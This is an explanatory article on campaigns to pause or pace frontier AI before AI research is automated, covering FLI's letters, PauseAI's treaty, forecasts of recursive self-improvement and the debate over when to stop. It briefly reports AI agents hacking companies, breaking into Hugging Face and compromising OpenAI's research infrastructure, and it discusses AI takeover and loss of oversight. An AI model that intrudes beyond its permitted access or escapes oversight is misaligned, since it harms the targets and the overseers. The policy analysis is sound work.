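# The argument for stopping frontier AI before AI research is automated

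## What pause advocates have demanded since 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the work of building their successors. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work. They train a new model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data, adjusting the model as they go. The total number of operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. Proposals to limit AI often set limits in terms of training compute because it roughly indicates how capable a model will be and an inspector can in principle measure it.

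AI companies increasingly use their models to do some of the engineering and research that produce better models, which is called research automation. In a modest case, a model writes some of a lab's code. In the most extreme case, called recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system designs and builds its own successor with little or no human help. Many people who worry about RSI expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

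Campaigners have asked for several kinds of restraint. A pause is a halt to training more capable general systems, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence that governments would lift only under stated conditions. Pacing is a milder measure in which companies slow or limit research automation while AI development continues. All of these raise the problem of verification, which is how parties to an agreement can check that the others are keeping it.

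In 2023, pause advocates campaigned to limit the size of the next model. They now argue that frontier AI development has to stop before AI takes over AI research, because stopping later may be too late.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, made the first widely noticed demand for a pause. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

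The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted developers to help lawmakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might become important to get independent review before training and to agree on a limit to the growth of compute, and the signatories said that point had come.

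By early May 2023 the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures on its open letter, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The total was 31,810 in August 2026, so the great majority signed in the first six weeks. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter leaked before its embargo ended and some people maliciously added other people's names to the list.

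In the same FAQ, FLI narrowed the demand to the very few organisations able to train something larger than GPT-4. Most AI research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. FLI proposed training compute as a proxy for "more powerful than GPT-4" and suggested that a pause could cover runs above some threshold, which it did not name. It conceded that the regulatory work would take longer than six months. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, which does not support a longer pause. As a precedent, FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted work on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming it.

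No leading lab paused. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023. A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, still described an "out-of-control and unregulated race" in *The Pause Letter* (2024). FLI had guessed in 2023 that the labs would privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. That pressure was evident from the start, but the labs' support for a slowdown did not become visible until July 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and bind every company at once. The report followed an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that OpenAI traced to its own internal testing.

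The best-known criticism from the letter's own side came within days from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He refused to sign and gave his reasons in TIME on 29 March 2023. (MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, did sign.) Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but said that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". He argued that the main danger begins when AI becomes smarter than humans, not when it competes with them, and that a lab might cross that line without noticing. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could well take half that long. If the first attempt failed, he argued, nobody would survive to try again.

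Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track all GPUs (the chips that train AI) and cap the compute anyone may use. They would lower the cap over the years, since better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In a later note he explained that this meant accepting the risk of another country's retaliation, not striking first with nuclear weapons.

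How far a six-month pause falls short depends on the claim that superhuman AI built under present conditions would kill everyone, which the article mostly asserts, and on the thirty-year estimate, which rests on an analogy with the history of the field. The case for a falling cap on compute depends on neither, because a fixed cap weakens each time someone finds a more efficient way to train. FLI's letter made no provision for this. Yudkowsky also attacked OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do "our AI alignment homework", meaning the research into making AI do what its makers intend. This was an early objection to one kind of research automation, although the moratorium Yudkowsky wanted would still have been defined in terms of training runs.

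### PauseAI's treaty and its marches

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a pause with no fixed end. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which also wants an indefinite global pause. Writing on behalf of PauseAI in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes point out that PauseAI US is a distinct organisation with its own leadership and approach.

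In October 2024, PauseAI proposed a treaty that would create an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites (PauseAI, 2024). Developers would need the new agency's approval to deploy a model and to start any training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives the example of 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That threshold is low, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had already passed it in 2019.

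The treaty would also set a much higher threshold, above which training would be forbidden unless the developer could guarantee safety. A general model would cross it if it had more than 10^12 parameters, if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or if its developers expected it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

In February the following year PauseAI (2025) reworded the text to ask for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. It no longer mentioned GPT-4 as a comparison and instead used an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the threshold had hardly changed. Models have improved a great deal since, and a treaty with these thresholds would in late 2026 halt all further frontier training until somebody could vouch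 for its safety. In both versions PauseAI also warns that the alignment problem may be unsolvable. If it is, PauseAI would never allow such training, and the pause would not be temporary.

PauseAI also changed its proposed route to a treaty. In 2024 it wanted the international AI safety summits to produce a treaty that every UN member would sign. By 2025 it judged that the summits had produced nothing binding, and it asked for a faster process that included the United States and China and gave no single country a veto.

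In the April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) calls the new body the AI Safety Agency. The proposal would also let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were proven safe, for instance because they objected to its instructions or to the values its makers had given it.

Critics fear that a pause would give careless companies time to catch up with careful ones. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI replies that this would be a fair worry about a fixed-length pause, but that under its own open-ended proposal nobody could resume before showing that AI can be built safely, however many companies had caught up. The reply holds only if governments keep to that standard, and PauseAI expects any real pause to be a political compromise.

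PauseAI's proposal would eventually affect university researchers and chip designers as well as a few labs. PauseAI describes the ban as covering "only the largest, general models", but it expects the cost of training to fall until someone could build a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. To prepare for that, it suggests a longer-term policy of limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and limiting advances in computer hardware.

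Da Rui and Fournes think five conditions are necessary for a pause:

1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework ready for use;
5. the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action before the moment passes.

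PauseAI works on building a public mandate, political will and readiness for a sudden event, and leaves expert opinion and policy drafting mostly to others. Da Rui and Fournes say politicians often accept the argument but do nothing because no voters are pressing them. Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support. One politician's remark is thin evidence for a theory of political change, though it fits the theory. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They campaign for a pause because a movement needs a single clear demand.

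PauseAI treats its protests as a display of numbers. PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two people, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). In February 2026 marchers went from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly back a pause. PauseAI's own two accounts put the turnout at 300 (Da Rui and Fournes) and around 500 (its news page), and both call the march the largest protest on AI safety up to then. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* puts the turnout at more than 300.

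Support jumped in September 2026, after a series of news reports about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction. Foot reported tens of thousands of new sign-ups within days. On 21 November campaigners marched from the BBC to Downing Street. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* puts the turnout in the hundreds, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* puts it at about a thousand, as does Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Other groups, Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK, organised a march on 5 December that also opposed data centre expansion. Even a thousand people in November is modest for a London march and small next to the number of sign-ups, but the growth is fast for an organisation that had raised under $600,000 in three years.

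### The call for a prohibition in 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed up with a more drastic demand. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

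The signatories were more varied than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser on AI to the Pope, and Prince Harry and Meghan. FLI's website showed 134,015 signatures in August 2026. The statement's own page showed a lower and presumably earlier count of 71,390, which included 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

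Members of such a wide coalition can agree on the statement's wording but interpret it differently. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On the statement's page, superintelligence means outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but in FLI's press release "most" is enough, so the prohibition would apply earlier under the press release's definition.

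FLI published a poll of Americans at the same time. In Hardin's summary, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. These are FLI's paraphrases, not the questions respondents answered, and answers about an unfamiliar technology can depend heavily on the wording. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the last figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That conclusion does not follow, because the other 95% may include people with no opinion and people who would like some regulation but no ban. The 64% is the better measure of support for the statement, though it concerns only the condition about safety.

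| Demand | What stops | For how long | Who stops it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, letter of 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs fail | Time, which labs should use to agree on safety protocols |
| PauseAI, treaty text of 2025 | Training general models above 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or 86% on MMLU | No fixed term | States, through a treaty and an international agency | A guarantee of safety, with democratic control |
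| Future of Life Institute, statement of 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No fixed term | Unstated, though a prohibition implies governments | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in |

The prohibition on superintelligence is the least clear of these demands about when it applies. An inspector can check whether a training run exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but developers would not build a superintelligence in one recognisable step, and the statement has no test for when ordinary frontier work becomes prohibited. It also leaves open who would decide that a consensus exists and how much public support counts as strong.

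### From larger models to self-improving ones

Research automation is not the trigger in any of the three. The 2023 letter comes closest, with one rhetorical question about automating away all jobs and another about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but neither the letter nor the 2025 statement mentions AI that does AI research.

FLI's pause would have left existing systems in use, so a lab could have fully complied while its current models wrote code, ran experiments and looked for better training methods. At the end of the six months, it would have trained a stronger model than it could have at the start. PauseAI's thresholds have the same gap, except where its agency's control over deployment or its limits on publishing algorithms happened to cover such work. The prohibition on superintelligence covers research automation only if someone can show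 that the automation amounts to developing superintelligence.

FLI started targeting research automation directly in 2026, as the leading companies began to automate much of their own research. On 8 June, it responded to a warning from Anthropic about self-improving AI by speaking of an approaching "runaway to superintelligence". On 28 September, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, replied to a call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive* (Brakel, 2026), he said that countries should press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until "the research to make it safe has been done". He credited the demand to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, and also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

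The wording is milder than in 2025. FLI asked for limits rather than a halt, and named neither a threshold nor a body to judge when the safety research was complete. On its own, the demand is closer to pacing than to a pause. FLI also treats recursive self-improvement as something companies already do, while a stricter definition would cover only systems that build their successors with hardly any human help. Under the looser definition, the demand applies immediately to the partial automation that the labs already had in September 2026.

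## Why they want the stop before AI research is automated

Pause advocates single out research automation because they expect it to make AI improve faster than people can respond. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI that does AI research speeds up the making of better AI.
2. Oversight, safety research and law move at human speed.
3. Nobody can tell in advance where the dangerous point lies.
4. A stop takes a long time to arrange.
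5. Stopping grows harder with time.

### Progress faster than oversight

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought Research, argues in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that automating AI research could speed up AI progress. He thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind AI's biggest innovations. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation of AI could help design the next. Transformer cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, suggesting that progress could become two to twenty times as fast. Davidson thinks capabilities might grow a thousandfold in a year. Both estimates are guesses about systems that nobody had built at the time.

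Speed would matter less if the people checking AI could speed up equally. Davidson fears that the worst risks would appear just when there was least time to deal with them. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 report on its own use of AI, OpenAI conceded that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem. It reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that human code review has become a bottleneck because its AI, Claude, writes so much code. It now also runs an automated reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Some oversight can therefore speed up too, if people trust one AI system to check another, but legislatures cannot speed up this way.

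Some pause advocates call the start of a fully automated research loop a "point of no return". They argue that humans might formally remain in charge but understand new techniques only through simplified explanations from the AI systems that discovered them.

AI researcher David Krueger argues that nobody will see this point coming, and compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff in fog. AI companies can extrapolate some measures of progress quite well, but Krueger objects that these measures don't capture what people care about, and that the trends could break if somebody found a much better way for machines to learn. Automated research makes such a discovery more likely. He also thinks that tests for familiar dangers, such as help with bioweapons, give little protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

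Krueger accepts that there may be no catastrophe ahead. Not knowing where the danger lies is a reason to stop only for someone who already thinks a catastrophe reasonably likely, and it was as good a reason in 2023 as it is now. The argument is tied to research automation because automation would accelerate AI progress, which would shorten the time between noticing a danger and meeting it.

### How long a stop takes

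Krueger thinks that for a lasting stop, the US government must first decide to pursue one, then reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and bring in the rest of the world. He expects this to take a long time, probably a very long time, but doesn't estimate how long. A pause by the United States alone would be quicker, but he thinks others would catch up within a few months or years.

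The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that an agreement takes 24 months and that the dangerous point is five years of progress away, measured at the pace of research before AI sped it up.

| Pace of research | Progress made in 24 months | Time until the dangerous point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old pace | 2.4 years | 50 months |
| 2 times | 4 years | 30 months |
| 4 times | 8 years | 15 months |

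If research runs at 1.2 times the old pace, negotiators reach the agreement with more than two years to spare, but at 4 times the old pace, the same length of negotiation ends nine months too late. The five-year figure is invented, and a real pace would not stay constant. If research kept accelerating, negotiations would have to start earlier than the table suggests to finish in time, though a frightening incident might shorten them.

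A single company can act much faster than governments. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August, OpenAI put further restrictions on its Astra model, and within a week Astra's computing power fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. But researchers moved to other models, which took up about 85% of the computing power Astra had lost, so a quick stop that covers one model may mostly move the work elsewhere.

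### Why waiting could make it harder

Krueger thinks a stop gets harder every day, as AI companies grow richer, manufacturers build more chips and institutions come to depend on AI. Michael Dickens, another advocate of an early pause, developed the point in July 2026 in reply to people who would wait until AI reaches human level because they expect a later pause to yield more safety research. He argues that companies would lobby hard against stopping because human-level AI would be worth so much money. He also argues that such AI would speed up capabilities work, probably more than safety work, because capabilities are easier to measure and AI tends to do best at tasks with measurable results.

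Dickens also expects secret research to become easier. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will have a harder time finding that person. But AI researchers also need large numbers of chips to test ideas, and someone in a garage would have few. Dickens's point is strongest if chips become plentiful or AI finds ways to do research with much less computing power.

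He also worries about companies that plan to stop at the last moment. They would have to accept a sure commercial loss to avoid a catastrophe that might not happen, and he doubts that anyone could judge the risk honestly under that pressure. AI able to replace most human labour would also change society so much that a plan made beforehand might no longer work.

Dickens himself raises the main objection, which is that the public already dislikes AI, and if it starts taking people's jobs, their anger could create enough political will to outweigh the money at stake. He hopes this happens but sees no reason to wait for it. PauseAI's surge in sign-ups in September 2026, after AI agents hacked companies, suggests that visible harm does prompt people to act. Whether a stop becomes easier or harder therefore depends on whether the opposition grows faster than the money at stake. But opposition driven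 by unemployment may come too late, because AI companies are automating their own coding and experiments first, and research automation may be far advanced before most other workers lose their jobs.

### How far automation has gone

The argument for stopping *before* research automation assumes that it is near but not complete. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, though Anthropic says its staff still set the goals. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success if Claude clearly finished the task without needing correction.

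In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. One reason to discount such answers is that METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found it to be weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at this kind of estimate.

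The closest thing to a test of research judgement comes from Anthropic. It picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at choosing the next step, but these results do not show that they have better judgement than the researchers.

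Anthropic's most complete example of automated research tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

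Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that more AI-written code is evidence of a helpful technology rather than "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The magazine also noted that Anthropic had filed to go public days before issuing its warning. Going public gives Anthropic a motive to exaggerate, but OpenAI's figures also support the warning.

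OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also found that month that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful cases on tasks of four to eight hours. In a second report in November, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

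### Whether AI is already speeding up AI

Finishing more tasks does not necessarily mean that better models arrive sooner. To estimate the overall effect, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

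If the estimate is right, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. If the two had contributed equally before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total: half the old pace from compute, plus one and a half from algorithms. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

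rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her rough estimate to ten times because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

The same formula also shows how much a shortage of computing power can slow research. To reach the fourfold pace in the illustration above, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast, and researchers would have to work 49 times as fast, unless experiment compute also grew. Davidson calls limited compute "the strongest objection" to a runaway loop, though he thinks AI might get around it by finding more efficient methods. METR saw no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted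 the analysis behind that finding too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

It is unclear how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from extra chips. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model he uses, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI.

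Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. From this he calculates that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast with the newest models, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger. The survey probably does understate it, because it compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already a useful research assistant, rather than with no AI. His criticism weakens the case for a tenfold speed-up much more than it weakens the case that some acceleration has begun.

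Work outside the AI companies gives another reason for doubt. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would its staff. In October, the leading models averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In November, Epoch tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, as its staff do, but they differ from building AI models.

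### Forecasts for 2027

The most alarming forecasts start from METR's estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Becoming superhuman in other fields may require data that faster thinking cannot produce.

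The same group's dates have shifted a lot within a year. Early in 2026 they put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now believe had occurred by November. These shifts make 2027 hard to rely on, but they also support Krueger's claim that nobody knows how close the danger is. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a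 pause.

### What "before" can still mean

By late 2026, Claude and OpenAI's agents already assist AI research every day by writing code, watching training runs and finding bugs. It is too late to stop before this assistance begins, so a pause could at most halt or reverse it.

Automation of AI research under human direction has partly begun. At this stage, AI does most of the engineering and runs the experiments, while people choose the goals and decide which results to trust. Anthropic thinks it is heading toward this stage, and OpenAI's research intern is an early version of it. A stop could still leave the remaining work to people, but it would have to restrict how companies use the models they already have.

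Full recursive self-improvement has not happened, so pause advocates can still aim for a stop before it does. Estimates of how much time they have differ. If negotiations began in December 2026 and took 24 months, the agreement would come at least a year after the date the AI Futures Project considers likely for a superhuman AI researcher. The group therefore wants the companies to pause first and governments to agree on a treaty afterwards. On Tadepalli's more cautious reading of the evidence, the treaty might still come in time.

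Anyone enforcing such a stop would need to know when AI research was close to being automated. One possible marker is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met if capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks, based on METR's assessment, that it already has.

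## The case for pausing later, slowing down or not stopping

Many people who accept that automated AI research could be dangerous do not want to stop frontier AI now. Some would pause only in the last months before AI becomes dangerous. Others would restrict only the riskiest research, and a few think that a long delay would harm people now alive more than it would help them.

### Saving the pause for the end

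A company can pause alone only until its rivals catch up. Supporters of a later pause want to use that limited time when it would improve safety most. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once a developer has a system ready for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across the board). Until then, safety researchers must practise on weaker models that may work differently. Afterwards they can test the real system, raise its capabilities a little at a time and have it help with the research.

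Bostrom supposes that safety work would then cut the risk of catastrophe at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5 or 10% a year for some time after. A month at the fastest rate removes almost a tenth of the risk, while a month at 5% a year removes less than half a percent. He chose these numbers only to illustrate the idea. If they are roughly right, the leading developer should save its lead for a pause at the end. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he concedes that the lead is now only a few months and that nobody can say who holds it.

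A researcher at Forethought Research has sketched a plan for governments to pause later. The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month at the start of an "intelligence explosion", and a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when it had started. During the month, governments would hold a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, automated armies, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. A country more than a month ahead would keep its lead. By then, the signs of an explosion might also convince politicians who ignore them now. The researcher admits that the plan would fail if progress were so fast that the explosion was well under way before the delegates met.

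Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible. She takes up four reasons people give for waiting:

- **Better AI would help with safety research during a later pause.** Grace replies that nobody can stop at the exact moment they choose. Braking takes a while, and AI keeps getting more dangerous in the meantime.
- **Society can pause only so much, and should not use up its chance early.** She thinks a first pause would make a second one easier, because governments would have built the machinery and people would no longer think it impossible.
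- **The public will turn against AI safety if a pause comes and no disaster was near.** She expects the opposite. Much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would gain confidence from seeing institutions change its course.
- **The models are not dangerous yet.** Some may be, she answers, and nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are. By the time everyone is sure, it will be very late to begin.

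Grace does not deny that stronger AI would do better safety research. Her first answer is a reason not to aim for the last moment, but it doesn't rule out planning to stop some time before then. Her second is about politics, whereas Bostrom's budget is about commercial competition, in which a company that uses up three months of its lead today will not have them next year. One critic of her post asked which kind of pause she meant. Under an international pause, nobody falls behind by stopping, so there is much less reason to save months of lead for later.

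Other critics doubted that practice helps. One argued that after the Covid lockdowns, opponents of such measures had years to organise, and many people now judge the measures more harshly than they did at the time. Grace's defenders replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while a halt at a few AI labs would barely affect most people. Another critic thought an early pause was equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a later one.

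Recent events show that governments can move quickly. In the summer of 2026, Fortune reports, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. One of Grace's critics inferred that Washington could order the big American labs to stop almost overnight and work out the details, including a deal with China, afterwards. But the suspension limited who could use finished models, and a lab can keep building better ones during such a suspension. The same critic thought that building political will would take up most of the time needed to bring about a pause, which is a reason to start campaigning now even if the pause comes later.

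### Pacing instead of stopping

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an early count in which about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

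The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different views could sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposes stopping.

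The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that promotes innovation, soon tried to define pacing. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that experts specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move researchers and chips to less dangerous work. This could include studying how to make AI safer, strengthening society's defences, running existing models for more customers, or building applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. For instance, a lab might move chips from agents that invent training methods to agents that repair security holes in widely used software.

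Unlike a pause, the Institute's plan would let the lab keep training more capable models, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The plan is mainly meant to prevent jumps like Claude Mythos, whose hacking skills alarmed governments, from arriving every week or day. The lab could also earn more from the models it already has, so the plan should meet less of the commercial resistance that Dickens expects a pause to face.

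In August 2026 the Institute for Progress did not think that research automation justified such limits yet. It recommended preparations that would be useful even if the danger proved small, such as better reporting by the companies and more money for the US government's AI testing centre. Epoch AI's index of capabilities then showed no recent acceleration. METR's estimate for Anthropic came later, but the Institute left its thresholds for others to set, so nobody can say whether a doubling of the pace would trigger its plan.

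Pause advocates find the letter too timid. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomed it as progress but compared it to a statement from engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a 90% chance of collapsing and say only that better commutes are "not guaranteed". He doubts that security measures or oversight would hold back AI that was rapidly improving itself, and would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz prefers Soares's wording on that point but thinks far fewer people would have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

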